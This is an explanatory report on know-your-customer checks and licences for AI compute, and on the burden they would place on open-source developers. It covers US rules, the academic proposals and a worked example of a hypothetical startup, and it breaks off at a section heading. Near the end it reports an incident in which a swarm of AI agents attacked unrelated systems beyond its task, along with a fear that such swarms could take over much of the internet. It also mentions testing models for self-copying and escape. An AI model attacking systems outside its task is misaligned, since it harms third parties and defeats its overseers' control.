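# Know-your-customer checks and licences for AI compute, and the objection that they would burden open-source developers

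## The proposals, and the developers they could affect

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks and licences for AI compute are two proposed ways of controlling who can build powerful AI models. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. It comes from specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make these companies verify who their largest customers are, much as banks do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter plan, under which cloud companies would have to turn away any large user who lacks approval. When the US Commerce Department drafted a rule on identity checks in 2024, the i2Coalition (2024), a trade group of internet infrastructure firms, replied with "grave concerns"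 about the harm to companies and to users who value their privacy. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download argue that a university group or a few volunteers lack the lawyers that large firms have to deal with forms and licence conditions, and that large firms also help governments write the rules. Some conditions may be impossible for open developers of any size to meet. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, warn of licensing schemes that openly released models could not satisfy.

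### How a developer gets compute

A developer can buy chips, rent them, get a grant of time on someone else's, or pool machines with other people. Buying at scale means building or leasing a data centre, which few can afford. Heim, Fist and colleagues observed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that the most advanced work took place inside the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres, or in partnership with one, as OpenAI worked with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Smaller developers mostly rent by the hour. US rules call this "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning that the customer runs software it chooses on the provider's machines. Using a finished chatbot over the internet does not count. Universities and non-profits often depend on grants of time on a public supercomputer or free credit with a cloud company.

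These routes matter because a check on rentals covers only the people who rent. Heim and colleagues wanted in-house use to count as well, so that a technology company could not escape the rules by calling its own training run "internal". Pooled machines leave a different gap, since no single provider sees the whole job. Free credit probably leaves no gap, because *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) included "complimentary" and trial offers in its definition of IaaS. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, wrote that draft.

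Training makes compute scarce. A model consists of numbers called parameters, often billions of them, which training adjusts. In each round, the chips run a batch of data through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the parameters to reduce that error. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, and training it on one chip would take centuries anyway, so developers split the work over thousands of chips. Those chips have to exchange results every round, and they sit idle if the links between them are slow. This is why Heim and colleagues stated in 2024 that training a large system requires chips in the same physical place. That requirement makes a few data centres look like a convenient place for checks.

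The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractions. FLOP is a total, like litres of water; FLOP per second is a speed, like the flow from a tap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out the sum that a cloud company would do for each customer:

total FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

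Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the job achieves. OpenAI published the model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to its model card, training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years' work for a single chip. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 FLOP per second. If the chips averaged 40% utilisation, which is an ordinary assumption, the training used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

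A cloud company already knows most of these quantities because it bills by the chip-hour. It can multiply them without looking at the customer's code or data, though working out what the customer ran on the chips is harder.

### Four duties that people confuse

People use "KYC" and "licensing" loosely for four duties: keeping records, checking identities, reporting to the government and obtaining permission. These duties fall on different parties, and a refusal means something different under each.

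Record-keeping is the proposal that burdens developers least. The compute provider records who used how much, and Heim and colleagues point out that providers already hold much of this information for billing. Customers don't have to submit an application that could be refused. If the provider fails to keep the records, the provider is in breach, not the customer. BIS's 2024 draft would have made providers hold identity records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account.

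KYC checks come from banking, where they are mainly identity checks but also involve some record-keeping and reporting. Under US law, a bank must identify each customer, assess the risk, examine risky customers more closely, keep monitoring the account and report suspicious activity to the government. It must also identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, so that criminals cannot hide behind shell firms. A person usually counts as a beneficial owner if they have substantial control of the company or own at least 25% of it, a test that BIS borrowed. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, enforces these rules.

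For compute, the duty to check would fall on the provider, and customers would have to supply information before they could use the chips. BIS's draft required providers to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, but to verify only foreign customers. The idea dates from a January 2021 executive order meant to help trace foreigners who rented American servers for cyberattacks, and large AI models were added later. If verification failed, the provider's procedures could include declining to open the account, monitoring it more closely for a time, or closing it. A developer that failed the check could lose that account, but it would still be allowed to train a model and might own chips or find another provider.

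Checks on training also differ from checks on inference, which means running a finished model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), training checks deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, while inference checks would have to handle a high volume of small requests, many generated by software. The proposals here mostly concern training.

BIS drafted two rules in 2024 that would have required reports to the government. The January draft would have had cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. A September draft in the Federal Register (2024) would have applied to developers themselves and to owners of large chip clusters. Each quarter, they would have reported their current work and their plans for the next six months, and developers would also have described their security measures and safety tests. Akin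 Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the thresholds as 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. A developer who must report can keep training without waiting for an answer, and breaks the rule only by failing to report or by reporting falsely.

A licence is official permission that someone must obtain before acting, and the authority can refuse it or take it away. Existing US licences for AI compute fall mainly on whoever ships the chips. An exporter needs one to send advanced chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, since 19 November 2026, a supplier also needs one if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to serve Chinese-headquartered companies on a large scale. Other proposals would license the developer.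 Heim and colleagues say that compute providers could, for example, cut off customers who have no licence to develop AI. The provider would then check for the licence when it checks the customer's identity. Being refused a licence has far more serious consequences than failing a KYC check, because the chips do not ship or the training run does not start, and switching to another cloud company does not help.

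### Open-weight and open-source models

An open-weight model is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download and run. With an open-source model, the code is also free to use and change, and on stricter definitions the training data, or a full account of it, is public too. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

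Policymakers often treat "open source" as if it meant "open weight". Nobel and colleagues find this in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and see a similar simplification in the EU's AI Act. They would rather judge how open each component is, including the data, code, weights and even compute. For a licence, though, the weights cause the problem, because once people have copied them, the developer cannot patch the copies, recall them or stop a harmful use. An open developer therefore cannot meet a licence condition that requires any of those things, however much money it has, while a company with a closed model can.

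A KYC check does not raise this problem, because it applies to the person renting the chips, whatever happens to the model afterwards. Some of the fiercest objections to "compute regulation" are specifically objections to licences.

### The open developers and their compute

Open developers are people or organisations that publish open-weight or open-source models, or build on them. Their training runs differ in size by a factor of more than a million.

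Large companies have done the biggest training runs for open models. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, on its own clusters, and reported using up to 16,000 H100 chips and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than ten times the estimate above for gpt-oss-120b. Meta may not keep releasing open models at this scale. Nobel and colleagues quote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promising in July 2025 to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

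Chinese laboratories now publish many of the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia cut down to comply with US export limits. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, according to DeepSeek's technical report. That is around 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about the same as OpenAI's model.

Some non-profit and university groups also train models from scratch. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its code and a full account of its data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, using up to 4,096 chips of a public supercomputer. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more raw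 compute than DeepSeek needed for V3, so academic developers can train large models too, at least where a state pays for the computer.

People who adapt existing models need very little compute by comparison. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, released s1, a reasoning model. They made it by further training an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked problems, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, or 10^19 FLOP, too little to fall under a rule aimed at large training runs. But people who adapt models depend on someone else publishing the original, so a rule that stops a large laboratory from releasing its weights affects them too.

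Volunteer collectives pool chips over the internet. In November 2024, a startup called Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained by 30 independent contributors, with up to 14 machines working at once across three continents. The team cut the traffic between machines about 400-fold, so ordinary internet links could do a job that normally needs a data centre's cabling. The training run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, around a fiftieth of the compute used for gpt-oss-120b. The claim that training requires chips in one place therefore had an exception within the year, though the model was much smaller than the most capable models of the time.

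These figures date from 2024 and 2025. Egan and Heim expected the compute used in leading training runs to keep doubling every six to twelve months, so today's largest runs are probably well above these figures.

### Main proposals and rules, 2023 to November 2026

- **May 2023:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asks the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI.
- **May 2023:** Microsoft calls for KYC checks in its policy blueprint, *Governing AI*.
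- **July 2023:** A bill in Congress proposes to ban support for remote use of export-controlled chips by China or Macau.
- **October 2023:** Egan and Heim publish their KYC scheme for compute providers.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tells the Commerce Department to seek reports on large training runs.
- **November 2023:** BIS requires licences for chip exports to Chinese-headquartered firms outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recounts.
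- **29 January 2024:** BIS proposes KYC checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies.
- **11 September 2024:** BIS proposes quarterly reports from developers of the largest models and owners of large clusters.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes S.B. 1047, a safety bill for the largest models.
- **October 2024:** BIS opens a pre-approval scheme to foreign data centres, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes.
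- **13 January 2025:** The AI Diffusion Rule extends licences for chips and closed model weights worldwide, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **June 2025:** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes KYC checks tied to compute licences.
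- **August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models begin to apply, with partial exemptions for open-source ones.
- **January 2026:** The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22, as Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS makes KYC procedures a condition of certain chip licences for China, in a rule in the Federal Register (2026).
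- **31 May 2026:** BIS confirms that the November 2023 licence requirement still applies.
- **19 November 2026:** A rule that BIS (2026) announced days earlier, on remote access to advanced chips, takes effect.

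## The case for identity checks by compute providers

Most supporters of identity checks worry about frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time. In 2023, Egan and Heim feared that such models could help non-experts design biological weapons or automate cyberattacks, and they wanted officials to have some warning. They also saw a gap in US export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could still rent time on one, and no US law required the cloud company to find out who was renting. They proposed addressing both problems by requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities.

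### Why start with the cloud company

Chips are easier to find, count and withhold than algorithms or data, and training a frontier model takes so many of them that very few customers can be doing it. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each H100 performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the same running time and utilisation give a figure nearer 38,000. Either way, no provider has many customers of that size, and far fewer companies can supply such a cluster than can offer bank accounts.

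Supporters also stress that providers keep billing records, so a regulator can ask a provider how much compute a customer has used.

Renting out chips allows more control over their use than selling them. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a December 2023 comment to BIS (Heim and Egan, 2023), compares the two. The US government can decide which country an exported chip goes to first, but after that it has no direct control over who resells the chip, who uses it or what for, and it cannot get the chip back. A few chips are fairly harmless, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into one large cluster. A cloud company sells computing power for a limited time, can see how much each customer uses, and can cut a customer off in the middle of a job.

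They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They argued that a ban would push those customers towards Chinese chips or towards clouds in less regulated countries, and that the United States would lose both their business and the ability to see what they were doing. They wanted to bar only organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign bodies that US firms need a licence to supply, and only from compute above the threshold. The risk of losing customers also gave them a reason to keep the checks light for everyone else, since customers who find American clouds a nuisance can leave.

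### The scheme, with one customer going through it

Suppose Larch, a startup with forty staff, wants to train an open-weight model on rented chips. Whether it faces checks depends first on the threshold, which Egan and Heim proposed to define as a total number of FLOP, starting at the level of the largest models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Officials might later lower the threshold as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models. In their December comment, Egan and Heim accepted Biden's higher figure of 10^26, which excluded every existing model but covered the next generation. This example uses their original, lower threshold.

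Larch rents 8,000 H100s for 50 days. At 40% utilisation they perform about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the contract comes to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 70% of the threshold, and Larch can sign without the full check. But the provider keeps a running total, which passes 50% of the threshold on day 37. This triggers the scheme's first warning, after which the provider is expected to monitor the customer.

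Training goes badly, and Larch asks for 30 more days. The longer contract would take it to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the provider starts the full check. A second warning comes on day 58, when Larch reaches 80% of the threshold. Larch will cross the threshold on day 73, and if the provider has not finished the check by then, it has to end Larch's access.

Larch's part in this is mostly paperwork. The provider might ask for:

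- proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number and the company's basic governing documents
- a list of directors, senior managers and board members
- the full name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of each key person and beneficial owner
- a short account of what the compute is for, and details of anyone to whom Larch is subletting it.

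The provider would check the answers against US and foreign government registries. According to the paper, most companies would probably have the ownership documents ready, because their banks ask for the same ones.

The stated purpose is harder to check. Larch writes that it is training a language model, and the provider cannot simply look to confirm this, but it can watch for usage that does not match the stated purpose. For example, it would question a customer who claimed to be running a finished chatbot but whose chip usage looked like training a new model.

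Next, the provider compares Larch with a set of "high-risk" profiles that the government would write. Some of the suggested factors are clear, such as being on a US sanctions list or requesting far more compute than the best current models need. Others require judgement, such as strong links to a "country of concern". The evidence for such links could be a board member's ties, internet addresses, large flows of data, or a director's current post at a research institution there. Unclear funding is another factor, and a customer that could not explain where its money came from might lose access.

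If one of Larch's directors also held a post at a Chinese university, the provider might have to report Larch to a new AI regulation unit that the scheme would set up in the Commerce Department. Reporting Larch would not mean refusing it service. The unit could look into Larch, do nothing, or tell the provider to pause the service if it found a breach of the scheme. Reporting could matter more to open developers than the forms do, because open projects often recruit across borders and rely on donations, both of which are close to the suggested warning signs.

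Under the proposal, providers that deliberately failed to comply would face penalties large enough to hurt them financially. The case for large penalties comes from banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. The proposal also suggests paying employees who inform on their companies.

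In the ordinary case Larch hears nothing more, finishes its model and publishes the weights.

That could change, because the scheme is designed so that other rules can be added later. In 2023 the leading American AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House about safety and security. If the government made those promises compulsory, the provider could confirm that a customer was keeping them "before permitting access". An identity check with that condition would work much like a licence. Open developers therefore have some grounds for calling KYC a first step towards licensing, though licensing would need a separate government decision.

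### Four roles for a provider

The following year, Heim, Egan and colleagues proposed a larger role for compute providers. They compared a provider to an airline, which keeps a security plan, records its passengers, checks their identities and sometimes refuses to let them board. A compute provider could likewise act as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects the model and its training data from theft. Large providers already have guards, firewalls and ways of separating customers' work. The group thought that these measures, with good practice by the customer, would stop most opportunists but almost certainly not state-backed hackers, and it suggested that governments might set stricter standards. An open developer benefits less from this protection than a closed one. Larch needs to protect its weights only until it publishes them, but it would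 presumably share the cost of any stricter standard through the rental price.

The provider could keep records of its customers and give officials totals, without names, showing how much compute different kinds of organisation have. If an AI system later caused serious harm, investigators could use the detailed records to trace who had trained it. The provider would disclose those records only when the law required it.

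Verification takes more work because the provider has to confirm who the customer is, then compare what the customer has declared with what the chips appear to be doing. The group suggested occasional spot checks, like tax audits, for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. Before giving a developer access to chips for a large training run, a provider could also ask for proof that the developer had told the government about the run.

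As an enforcer, a compute provider acts on violations. It controls the machines, so it can easily cut off an account, or it can take milder measures such as stopping one job, reducing the number of chips or imposing a fine. The group wanted to keep enforcement separate from verification because evidence against a customer may come from elsewhere, such as the police, and a court may be better suited than a cloud company to deal with it. In 2024, a provider could not block one particular model while leaving the account open unless it looked at the customer's code or data.

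### What a provider can tell without reading the customer's data

How well a provider could do these jobs depends on what it can see. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, read the privacy policies of several, and sorted the available information by how close it comes to the customer's work.

| What the provider has | What it reveals | Whether a customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
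| Account details, such as names, payment cards and internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Often, by giving false details |
| Billing records: the type and number of chips, and the hours | The most compute the customer can have used | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster data, such as power use and traffic between machines | Which machines are working together, and probably whether they are training a model | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
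| Machine-level data, such as how busy each chip and its memory are | A closer count of operations, and the kind of job | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | The model's design and what it learned from | Providers cannot normally look |

Training a large model produces a recognisable pattern of activity. Thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange results with each other in regular bursts and have little contact with the internet. Chips serving a chatbot have different traffic because they have to keep answering users.

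Software can learn to tell such patterns apart. The group cited a classifier, trained on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster, that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. The group was rightly cautious about this result. Researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs and ten of them were frontier training runs, a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs and about fifty other jobs. The group therefore suggested using the classifier to check customers' declarations, with a person following up the doubtful cases.

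Billing records are much more reliable, but less specific. They show a customer's total compute use, which could have gone into one big model, several small ones or a chatbot service. Egan and Heim observed that a developer's total usage may be two to four times what the training itself takes, once trial runs and corrections are included. With a threshold of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a customer whose finished model took only 5 × 10^24 could therefore set off a check. Apertus, the Swiss universities' open model, took about 6 × 10^24, so a similar project on rented chips could fall into the same class as GPT-4. Heim and colleagues proposed letting developers show that they had used the rest on smaller experiments, but this would put the burden of proof on the developer.

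A provider cannot tell from power use or billing which data went into a model, whether the developer ran a particular safety test, or what the developer intends to do with the weights. The group hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually help. Many newer chips have a sealed area where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing inside. In principle, the chip could certify one fact about the job, such as that a certain test was run, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully proved this in commercial use.

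### Who would carry the burden

Supporters respond to the complaint about red tape mainly by arguing that the checks would affect few developers. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to cover "a handful of models" in 2023, all from developers who could afford to comply, given that GPT-4's training had cost an estimated $50 million. They also expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either a tiny fraction of the threshold or far more. A customer spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team, which already wants to know whether the customer can pay. The duty to check would fall on providers such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, which have ample compliance staff.

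The argument holds up well for a customer like Larch. Its 80 days of compute use total about 15 million chip-hours, or $38 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The cost of collecting passports and company records is trivial by comparison.

The argument relies on the size of a job as a sign that the customer is rich, which works less well when the compute is donated. A university group with a grant of computing time may run a very large job on a very small budget, and a cloud company's free credits could put a non-profit in the same position. Such a group could still fill in the forms, but it would take longer and have fewer resources to fall back on if the provider suspended its account during an investigation.

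The authors conceded that the number of developers above the threshold would also grow. They expected the largest training runs to grow between 8-fold and 64-fold in three years, so many developers behind the leaders would cross the threshold too if officials left it unchanged. Regular reviews are supposed to prevent this, and keeping the burden small depends on officials carrying them out.

Small customers would still face some checks below the threshold. The same paper suggested combining the scheme with the identity rules that President Trump had ordered in 2021 against foreign hackers. "Light touch" checks would apply to all rentals, even a student's rental of a single chip, and the full procedure only to the largest. Heim and Egan also wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much compute each region was renting below the threshold, which would not burden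 anybody. They wanted providers to tell one another about customers who were getting close to the threshold.

This affects how well these papers support the rule that BIS drafted in January 2024, which covered every foreign customer of an American cloud. Heim and colleagues declined to assess that part of the draft. They reported criticism that it would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and American competitiveness, and replied only that their own, narrower focus avoided much of the problem. They also thought their plan would have a limited effect on competition, but left a detailed analysis to others. The argument that checks would impose only a light burden therefore depends on a high threshold, and does not apply to a rule without one.

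The scheme has other acknowledged limits. It would miss dangerous models that need little compute. Customers might split a job between providers or hide behind shell companies. Those who care most about privacy might move abroad, which is why both papers call for international agreement. Banks' experience shows that KYC can become costly.

Microsoft called for KYC in May 2023, and its president, Brad Smith, repeated the idea to the Senate that September, alongside a plan for licences. Microsoft rents out chips on a vast scale, so it was proposing a duty that would apply to itself. Egan and Heim welcomed this support but warned that cloud companies understand the technology much better than officials do, so the government would need outside experts to guard against regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates.

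### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The Biden order that began putting these ideas into practice lasted until January 2025, and researchers have continued to develop them since. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still relies on multiplying chips, time and utilisation, the calculation that makes billing records useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further than Egan and Heim by proposing that providers turn away large customers who lack official approval.

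In Congress, the argument has become mostly about China. As of January 2026, BIS did not regard cloud computing services as exports, according to *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill the House passed that month would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips through licences and penalties. BIS issued its own rule in November without waiting for the bill, according to Dille (2026) in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

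In a draft House bill of 11 January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, proposed making providers verify all their foreign customers. If a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", a category borrowed from tax law, the provider would have had to inform the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department would have barred the customer if it found them using the service for malicious cyber activity.

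The draft's heading mentions training AI models, but its duty to verify customers' identities has no compute threshold. A foreign hobbyist adapting an open model on one rented chip would have faced the same check as a company training a rival to GPT-4. The draft included none of the measures Egan and Heim had proposed to keep the burden small.

The bill that Gottheimer introduced in June with the Republican John Moolenaar is much milder. It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect a Chinese customer of misusing their chips. Companies now take a legal risk if they tell anyone, because current law generally forbids them to disclose customers' content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The official record of the bill, *Cloud Security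 Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is consistent with this account. It gives the bill's purpose as providing "exceptions for notifications" about specified foreign entities, and lists the sections of federal law on disclosing stored communications. The House received the bill on 30 June and sent it to the Judiciary Committee.

The bill's two sponsors have described it differently. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, said the bill "will require" cloud companies to protect their products by verifying their users' identities. That would be a KYC duty, and it sounds more like the January draft. The rest of the announcement, like Gottheimer's, is about giving companies the freedom to report.

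Egan and Heim's scheme also faces this legal obstacle, since a provider can hardly report high-risk customers to the government if the law forbids it to hand over their records. But permission to report gives a provider no reason to find out who its customers are. A provider that never asks will have little to report, and officials would still have no list of who is training the largest models. Small developers would have no new forms to fill in. However, a cloud company might report a developer with foreign ties based on its own suspicions, without the published threshold and government-written risk profiles that the 2023 scheme would have supplied.

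## The case for licences

Identity checks alone would not require Larch, the imaginary startup renting 8,000 chips, to get the government's permission to train its model, so training would go ahead unless someone intervened. Under a licensing system, Larch could not start until officials had reviewed its evidence and agreed. They could also attach lasting conditions, such as guarding the weights against theft. Supporters think this is worth the delay because some of the harms they fear can't be undone.

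### Four things a government could license

People who call for "AI licensing" may have any of four permissions in mind, and not all of them control access to compute.

| What the licence covers | Who applies | What stops without it | Does it control access to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre | The operator, for each site | The site cannot host the largest training runs or models | Yes, for every customer of the site |
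| A training run | The developer, before each large run | That run | Yes, if the provider must see the licence before supplying chips |
| A developer | The developer, once, with renewals | All its work above the threshold | Yes, on the same condition |
| The release of a model | The developer, usually after training | Publishing or selling that model | No, because the developer has already used the chips |

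The middle two rows depend heavily on the cloud company. If it doesn't have to ask to see a licence, Larch could train without one, and the government might not find out until months later. This is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* ties licences to KYC checks.

Timing is a problem for all four to some degree. Before training, officials have no model to test, so they must judge Larch by its plans, its security and perhaps its record. After training, they can test the model itself, but by then Larch will have spent $38 million on chips, and a refusal could put it out of business. An agency can also combine categories by attaching conditions to a licence. It might let Larch train only if Larch promises not to publish the weights without further approval, which would make the training licence a release licence as well.

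### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman of OpenAI made the best-known proposal for licences. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence. Under his plan, developers would have to show that their models met safety standards, which might include testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other machines. Independent experts would audit the results.

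When a senator asked how to set the threshold for a licence, Altman said one based on compute would be easiest, though he would prefer one based on what a model could do. A developer without a licence would have to stay below the threshold. Altman said he did not want to slow down small companies, researchers or open-source developers. He did not describe an appeals process or any role for cloud companies, so his plan would license the developer's work but perhaps not the chips. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

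Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* nine days later. It proposed one licence for developers of "highly capable" models and another for the data centres where they build and run those models. A developer would give notice of a large training run, assess the risks and have internal and external testers examine the model before release. A data-centre operator would have to satisfy the regulator about cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems, and possibly export controls.

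Microsoft's proposal controls compute the most directly of the four, since an operator without a licence could not host the models at all. It is also very hard to reconcile with open weights. If the models could run only on licensed premises, developers could not publish the weights, even if the rule had no provision on open source.

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They saw three problems with the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly through copying or theft. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting to keep officials informed, and some means of making developers comply, such as licences. A developer would apply to a government body, with risk assessments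 and outside scrutiny as evidence, and could not deploy the model widely if the body refused.

The group was more tentative about licences for training. A model can do harm before release if someone steals it, which is a reason to check models earlier, but a training licence would be a heavier burden. Of the two licences, only this one would restrict a developer's access to chips. The group suggested 10^26 FLOP as one possible way to define the models concerned. It also warned about regulatory capture and harm to innovation, and thought it might be prudent not to publish the weights of potentially dangerous models until someone had shown that it could be done safely.

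Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, released a one-page framework that September. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To keep it, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, but the framework did not specify what would happen to a company that was refused a licence. It mentioned hardware only in connection with exports to rivals such as China, and it set no compute threshold, so a small developer of facial-recognition software could have needed a licence while a much larger training run did not. In September 2026 the senators were urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI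 bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Why lawsuits and recalls may come too late

The law usually lets companies sell risky products and makes them pay if somebody gets hurt. The prospect of paying is supposed to make them careful. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that this fails when a company could never afford to pay for the damage it might do, or when victims would have trouble tracing the harm to whoever caused it.

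Larch fits the first case. Suppose it owns $40 million, and publishing its model carries a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. But Larch can pay no more than it owns, so its expected damages are 1% of $40 million, or $400,000. If $5 million of extra testing would halve the risk, it would spare the public $50 million of expected harm but save Larch only $200,000 in expected damages. If Larch is worried only about lawsuits, it will skip the testing unless something else, such as a licence, requires it.

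These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether the true risk is near 1%. The argument also applies most strongly to developers with the least money, which is awkward for supporters of licences because Altman and others promised to spare those developers. Compulsory insurance might solve part of the problem without a licence, if insurers could price a disaster that has never happened. Shavell also gave a reason to prefer lawsuits. Companies often understand their own risks better than officials do, and this is true of AI developers.

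Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants both AI laws and liability. He thinks that liability is not enough by itself, and that a company that obeys an AI law should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Published weights differ most from other products in that their developer can't recall them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, but could withdraw it within days because the model ran on machines that OpenAI controlled. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers access to its LLaMA models, someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies. The leak is good evidence that a developer can't take weights back, but because no known disaster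 followed, it does little to show that officials should have stopped this particular model.

Supporters of licences can make a strong argument from the fact that an official who wrongly delays a release can approve it a month later, but one who wrongly allows it cannot undo the decision. Waiting looks sensible if the possible harm is extreme and we would learn a lot from a few weeks of testing.

Refusing a licence looks less sensible if equally capable weights are already public, because it then prevents very little. Delay can also do permanent damage, for example to a patient who needed a treatment that the model would have helped to find. And officials have to be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks governments should have the power to block models, but concedes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part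 2”* (2026) that contested judgement calls are probably unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still poor. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject licensing as unworkable and harmful.

Publishing a model is irreversible, which is a reason to license releases. It does not justify controlling compute, since Larch could train its model freely and ask permission before publishing it. To justify restricting access to chips, supporters need to point to harms that happen before release, either because someone steals the model or because it does damage while only its developer has it.

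The second possibility was mostly speculation in 2023, but it no longer is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. He acknowledges that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei heads a rival company and may be wrong about the timing, but the incident shows that checking models only at release could miss some risks. It is much stronger evidence about frontier companies than about a university group training a model like Apertus.

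### Aviation, medicines and nuclear plants

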